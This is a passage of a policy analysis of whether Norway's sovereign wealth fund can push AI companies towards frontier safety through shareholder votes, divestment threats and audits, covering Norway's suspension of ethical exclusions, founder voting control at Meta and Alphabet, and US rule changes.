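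NBIM has become less likely to support sustainability proposals in general. It backed 160 in 2024 and 73 in 2025, according to IPE (2026), a news outlet for pension investors. Fewer proposals reached the ballot, 316 compared with 472, and NBIM's rate of support fell from 34 to 23 percent. At the 2024 rate, it would have backed about 107 proposals in 2025. The smaller number of proposals therefore accounts for about 53 of the drop of 87, and the lower rate of support for the other 34. NBIM blames the quality of the proposals, many of which it considered misdirected or immaterial.

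### Did any company change?

AI proposals have won respectable support when founders' votes are excluded. Of the 18 that came to a vote in the 2025 season, eight won more than 20 percent of independent votes, and five of those won more than 30 percent, according to Majority Action. When all votes are counted, average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, Glass Lewis calculates.

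The latest fall in average support is probably due more to new proposals than to investors losing interest. The training data proposals at Meta and Alphabet won almost the same support as the year before, and support for one at Amazon on data centres and emissions fell only from 20.1 to 18.4 percent. New proposals with little support, such as the one on water use at Alphabet, which won 1.5 percent, pulled the average down.

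A public endorsement from NBIM does not guarantee a better result. Before Meta's 2026 meeting, The Next Web noted that a similar proposal on antisemitism had won nearly 47 percent of independent votes in 2025, and suggested that support could rise because the fund was now publicly challenging the company. Support instead fell to about 21 percent. The two proposals may have differed in detail, and support might have fallen further without NBIM, but other investors did not follow the fund in large numbers.

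None of these companies has clearly changed how it handles AI because of a vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* identifies one proposal that might have influenced the company, the one on AI oversight. But Alphabet created its new committee more than six months before it published the ballot, so the proposal may have played no part in that decision.

Microsoft is a better test because ordinary shareholders' votes count in full. It acted on the Israeli military's use of its cloud after press reports, before the December 2025 vote. Investor Advocates for Social Justice notes that Microsoft's first review missed the misuse and that the company began a second only after journalists exposed it. Microsoft published a summary of the second review in June 2026, but it had promised to share the findings, so the vote may have made little difference. The filers complain that the summary leaves out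 the methodology and sets no deadlines for improvement.

The vote did help the campaign grow. The same due diligence proposal is on the ballot for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026, and its backers now hold more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. The two main voting advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, have recommended votes against two Israel-related human rights proposals, presumably including this one, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Supporting the proposal would reverse NBIM's 2025 vote. If the campaigners lose, they should get at least one more chance, since Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

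Public pressure has a slightly better record outside AI. The pipeline company Kinder Morgan made its modest promise on climate risks directly after the vote on NBIM's own proposal.

### What the proposals are about

Even a successful campaign would have done little for the safety of frontier AI, because the proposals address other subjects. The next table sorts 20 proposals by subject. They all concern AI or the human rights risks of cloud and data services, and they come from Microsoft's meetings in December 2024 and December 2025 and the 2026 meetings of Meta, Palantir and Alphabet.

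| Subject | Proposals | Backed by NBIM |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights risks of cloud, data and AI services | 6 | 5 |
| Energy, climate and water | 5 | 0 |
| Training data | 4 | 0 |
| Misinformation and censorship | 3 | 2 |
| Privacy of chatbot users | 1 | 1 |
| Board oversight of AI | 1 | 0 |
| Dangerous capabilities, loss of control or security of frontier models | 0 | 0 |

The human rights proposals bear on AI governance because it matters whether a company can see what a military customer does with its AI, and stop it. But none of the 20 proposals is about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether it might evade human control, or what test result should stop its release. The proposal on board oversight at Alphabet comes closest, and NBIM voted against it.

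A proposal on frontier safety could probably be written to meet NBIM's criteria. For example, shareholders could ask Alphabet to publish the results of outside safety tests on its most capable models. This would seek disclosure without dictating strategy, and NBIM already called for independent verification in its 2023 statement. To support the proposal, NBIM would still have to decide that Alphabet's current reporting has a significant gap.

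## The case that shareholders cannot secure frontier AI safety

Sceptics argue that governments have to make frontier AI safe because shareholders have neither the power nor the motive to do it. If shareholders asked Alphabet to publish outside safety tests of its most capable models, the founders could vote the proposal down on their own. Sceptics add that NBIM cannot credibly threaten to sell its shares in the largest AI companies, and that the fund makes money when AI advances quickly.

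### Who has the votes

Founders held 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta's 2026 annual meeting and 52.9 percent at Alphabet's, according to Glass Lewis, although they own less than 20 percent of either company by value. If every other shareholder at Meta backed a proposal, it would still lose with 39.2 percent of the vote.

Shareholders at both meetings voted on proposals to end dual-class shares and give every share one vote. The proposals failed, with 26.5 percent support at Meta and 31.2 percent at Alphabet. If the founders voted against them and every other shareholder took part, outsiders cast 39.2 percent of the votes at Meta and 47.1 percent at Alphabet. About two thirds of the outside votes would then have supported the proposals (68 percent at Meta and 66 percent at Alphabet).

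Two thirds is a minimum because many outside shareholders do not vote, which makes the founders' share of the votes cast larger than their share of all votes. Mr. CorpGov's figures for independent support at Meta imply that outsiders cast only about 31 percent of the votes at that meeting. If so, about 85 percent of the outside votes were for equal voting rights.

Defenders of shareholder campaigns can reply that most such proposals would not bind the board even if they passed, so their influence always depended on persuasion. Founders can still see how independent shareholders voted, and no founder controls Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia. But the founders of Meta and Alphabet also decide who sits on the board, so directors can ignore the other shareholders and keep their seats.

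Some companies that develop frontier AI give outside investors even less say. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune described its plans in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their own company. They lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. One percent of Anthropic's ordinary shares would give NBIM about half a percent of the vote on those other matters, assuming the remaining votes were spread evenly.

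Weak shareholder rights could even help safety. Trustees who own no stock may find it easier to delay a profitable model, and a structure like Anthropic's protects them from investors who object to the lost profit. NBIM voted for equal voting rights at Meta, but at Anthropic equal rights could make it easier for investors to demand faster development. However, Anthropic's structure requires outsiders to trust the trustees and founders. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written after the struggle over OpenAI's board, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued that even creative governance structures will have difficulty restraining the profit motive.

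NBIM had no votes at OpenAI, which was still unlisted in September 2026, and almost none at the newly listed SpaceX.

The fund also has indirect interests in AI developers, because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it. The fund's stake of about 1.3 percent in Microsoft therefore gave it an indirect interest in roughly 0.35 percent of OpenAI's value, but no votes in OpenAI. Microsoft's managers decide how to use any rights Microsoft has as an investor. NBIM can ask Microsoft's board what it knows about the safety of OpenAI's models and what tests Microsoft requires before selling them to customers, but it cannot demand an answer from OpenAI.

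### How Norway suspended ethical exclusions

A shareholder with few votes may still have influence if a company fears that the shareholder will sell. Ethical exclusion was the fund's most realistic way to sell its shares in the largest companies, but Norway suspended new exclusions in November 2025, largely to protect the fund's technology shares.

The suspension followed a sale unrelated to AI. In August 2025, under heavy pressure at home over the war in Gaza, the fund sold its 1.2 percent stake in Caterpillar, the US maker of construction machinery. The stake was worth $2.1 billion at the end of June, according to an article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The Council on Ethics had concluded that Israel was using Caterpillar's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property in systematic violation of humanitarian law. The fund had never before sold its stake in a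 non-Israeli company over actions in Israel and the Palestinian territories.

The Republican senator Lindsey Graham criticised the sale, as did the Trump administration, according to The Media Line's *US ‘Troubled’ Over Norway’s Boycott of Caterpillar Allegedly Tied to Gaza War*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Graham that the government had no role in the fund's decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Norway’s Leader Defends Wealth Fund in Message to US Senator* (2025).

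Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, feared that the Caterpillar decision would become a "template" and that the fund would have to sell as much as $230 billion of technology shares, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). That was about 11 percent of the fund, and more than a hundred times the value of the Caterpillar stake. The Council planned to look at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet soon, he said in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech*. A UN special rapporteur had reported in July that the three companies gave almost all of Israel's government access to their cloud and AI technologies.

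He said such sales would be unacceptable because they would undermine the fund's purpose as a broad global investor and threaten the Norwegian welfare state, since the fund pays for about a quarter of the annual budget.

The governing Labour Party put its proposal to the Storting on 4 November and won the vote the same day, without the usual committee stage, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. The vote was 85 to 17, according to JNS's *Amid US pressure, Norway halts sovereign wealth fund’s boycott of Israel*. The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party voted with the government. Under interim guidelines introduced three days later, the Council on Ethics passes information about companies to Norges Bank but no longer recommends excluding them, according to its *Annual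 Report 2025*. Norges Bank may not exclude companies on ethical grounds either.

Cecilie Hellestveit, an expert in international law, resigned from the Council in protest after eleven years. She argued that the technology holdings had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). In *Hvorfor bytte ut et vinnerlag?*, an interview with Yttredal (2026) in the newspaper Klassekampen, she said that the large technology companies take care to keep their distance from international crimes. She also said that if the Council had recommended excluding Microsoft or Palantir, Norges Bank would have refused in order to preserve the character of the fund. She cited as precedent PetroChina, a Chinese oil company that the Council recommended excluding over corruption. After two rounds,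 Norges Bank chose to engage with the company instead.

Hellestveit is right that the Council could only advise. But Norges Bank had followed its advice on Caterpillar, so Stoltenberg could not be sure that it would refuse next time. The practical result for the AI companies is much the same whether Norges Bank would never have excluded a company as large as Microsoft or might have done so if politicians had not stopped it. Arild Hermstad, the leader of the Greens, concluded that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

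The threat of exclusion seemed to work on other companies. Hellestveit told Yttredal that 90 percent of the companies the Council contacted promised to fix the problem or pull out of the activity. The figure is her own, and she was defending a system she helped run, but it suggests that the suspension also weakened the fund's private dialogue. Large US companies were not always exempt. The fund excluded Walmart over labour and human rights violations and readmitted it in 2019, after reforms that NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* (2025) attributes to 15 years of engagement. Pressure that takes 15 years to work would do little for frontier AI safety.

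Exclusion was also a poor fit for frontier safety because it might not apply before a model had harmed anyone. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) concern companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of fundamental ethical norms. Selling AI to an army that commits war crimes could qualify, but it is much less clear that weak testing of a new model alone would.

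### What the expert committee proposed

A government-appointed committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, reviewed the ethical rules and reported on 15 October 2026. Under its proposals, the Council would keep assessing companies but would stop recommending what to do about them. If the Council found a risk of serious ethical breaches at a company, Norges Bank would as a rule try to influence the company first and could exclude it if that failed.

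The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, because extensive exclusions could reduce the fund's return (Tveitdal, 2026, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*). The largest AI companies would benefit most from such a rule, since they are the most expensive to exclude. In its instructions to the committee, the government had already noted that the fund would find it harder to remain a global index fund if it could not own the world's largest companies (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, NRK).

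According to Tollersrud's analysis for NRK, *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (2026), the Council's advice to Norges Bank would no longer be public. The names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them would be, NHH Bulletin notes. Privacy could help Norges Bank, since a company may give way more easily to a private ultimatum than to a public accusation. But outsiders could not tell whether the bank had issued an ultimatum. Hellestveit thinks openness also protected the fund from political attack. When Americans complained of bias, the Council could point to similar decisions about Chinese and Indian companies.

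Gjedrem said that the fund had never been a tool of influence and should not be one, according to FriFagbevegelse's *Ny rapport om Oljefondet* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a proposal to try influence before exclusion. He presumably meant that NBIM should press companies to protect the fund from financial and ethical risk, but not to pursue wider political goals. A campaign to make frontier AI safer for everyone could easily count as a wider political goal.

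Amnesty International called the proposals the most serious setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in two decades. In Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain*, John Peder Egenæs, the head of Amnesty's Norwegian branch, warned that companies could stay in the fund despite serious human rights risks, even after talks had failed, and that some investments could become too important to exclude. He also said that other investors and companies watch what the fund does. Amnesty's main worry is well founded for AI companies, because the committee kept the option of excluding them but gave Norges Bank a financial reason not to use it.

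The government has not yet decided. Støre said on the day the report came out that the government would send it out for consultation and then make a proposal, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Stoltenberg has told LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation, that the framework due in 2027 will build on the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for companies, according to LO (2026). Labour needs the Socialist Left and the Greens to pass its budget, and both parties attacked the report. But Labour suspended the old rules with votes from the right, and it could pass new ones the same way.

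Foreign pressure will probably continue whatever the Storting decides. Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, spoke of a growing gap between Norwegian and foreign expectations of the fund, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026).

### Whether the fund gains from caution

Even with more votes and a credible threat to sell, NBIM might not want AI companies to slow down. Its mandate puts returns first, and it owns many technology shares. If Alphabet holds back a model for six months of extra testing, its share price may fall and the fund will lose money. Norway's politicians have a similar interest, as Stoltenberg's defence of the technology holdings showed.

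The opposing argument is that an investor with shares in many companies loses money when one of them harms the rest. The legal scholar Madison Condon developed this argument for climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), reasoning that large diversified investors can gain from cutting an oil company's emissions even when the oil company itself loses. Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum, in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), list investors among the groups that can steer AI companies towards the public interest, along with workers, the media and governments.

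A rough calculation shows how the argument would work for the fund. The five big AI companies make up about 12 percent of its share portfolio. If stricter safety work lowered their value by 10 percent, the portfolio would lose 1.2 percent. The fund would still gain overall if the same work prevented an expected loss of more than about 1.4 percent on the other 88 percent of its shares (1.2 divided by 0.88). Removing a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster that would cut the value of those shares by 30 percent is worth 1.5 percent, which would be just enough. An investor who owned only the five AI companies would lose the full 10 percent and get none of this benefit.

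But this calculation leaves out some of the cost of caution. Slower progress would also hurt part of the 88 percent, since hopes for AI have raised share prices outside the technology sector. If that part fell by even 1 percent on average, the fund would need to avoid a loss of about 2.4 percent to break even. Nobody knows the chance of an AI disaster well enough to say whether extra safety work would pay for itself under either calculation. An NBIM analyst who doubts that the risk is large can therefore use the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion.

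Tallarita raises a more general objection in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), also using climate change as the test case. He argues that large index investors have much weaker reasons to fight such harms than the theory suggests, partly because much of the damage falls outside their portfolios. The same is true of AI. If a model helped someone carry out an attack in a poor country, the victims' losses might barely register in the fund's returns.

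A developer may rush for fear of losing customers to a rival, but the fund owns shares in most of the listed rivals and loses little when sales move between them. It could ask all of them for the same safeguards at once. This approach would work less well when the rival is OpenAI or another developer in which the fund has little or no direct stake. NBIM could make the financial case for caution, but its mandate does not oblige it to, and its chief executive has mostly urged companies to adopt AI faster.

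### US rules and the White House accord

US rules affect whether shareholders can vote on AI. A company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot would normally ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to agree. In November 2025 the SEC announced its staff would not review these requests for the coming season of shareholder meetings.

In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot. SEC staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and four reached the ballot. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis. At the 2025 rate, two or three of the seven would have reached it. Alphabet, by contrast, gave notice of only one exclusion in each year, and Meta's notices fell from two to none.

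The SEC has since gone further, and by September 2026 it was moving to scrap federal oversight of shareholder proposals, according to Holloway. Microsoft's promise to preserve proposal rights through 2027 helps campaigners there, but it is voluntary, temporary and limited to one company. Investors who lose the right to file proposals can still meet directors and vote against them. NBIM already relies on those methods, so it would lose less than the small investors who file most AI proposals, though it would have fewer proposals to support.

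The US government has obtained something from AI companies that NBIM requested in 2023. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

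This is strong evidence for the sceptics. More than three years after NBIM requested independent audits, no AI developer has publicly credited the fund with getting one. The White House had a deadline within about two months of the accord. Its list also includes OpenAI and Anthropic, where NBIM had no votes.

The accord is voluntary, however, so the companies can break it without breaking the law. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies should have hired their auditors. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures may never test whether a model is dangerous.

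Shareholders could help a little here. NBIM could ask the boards of Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia which auditor they have hired, whether the auditor may examine unreleased models, and how much of the findings they will publish. It could also ask Microsoft and Amazon, which are not among the six companies, to accept the same audits.
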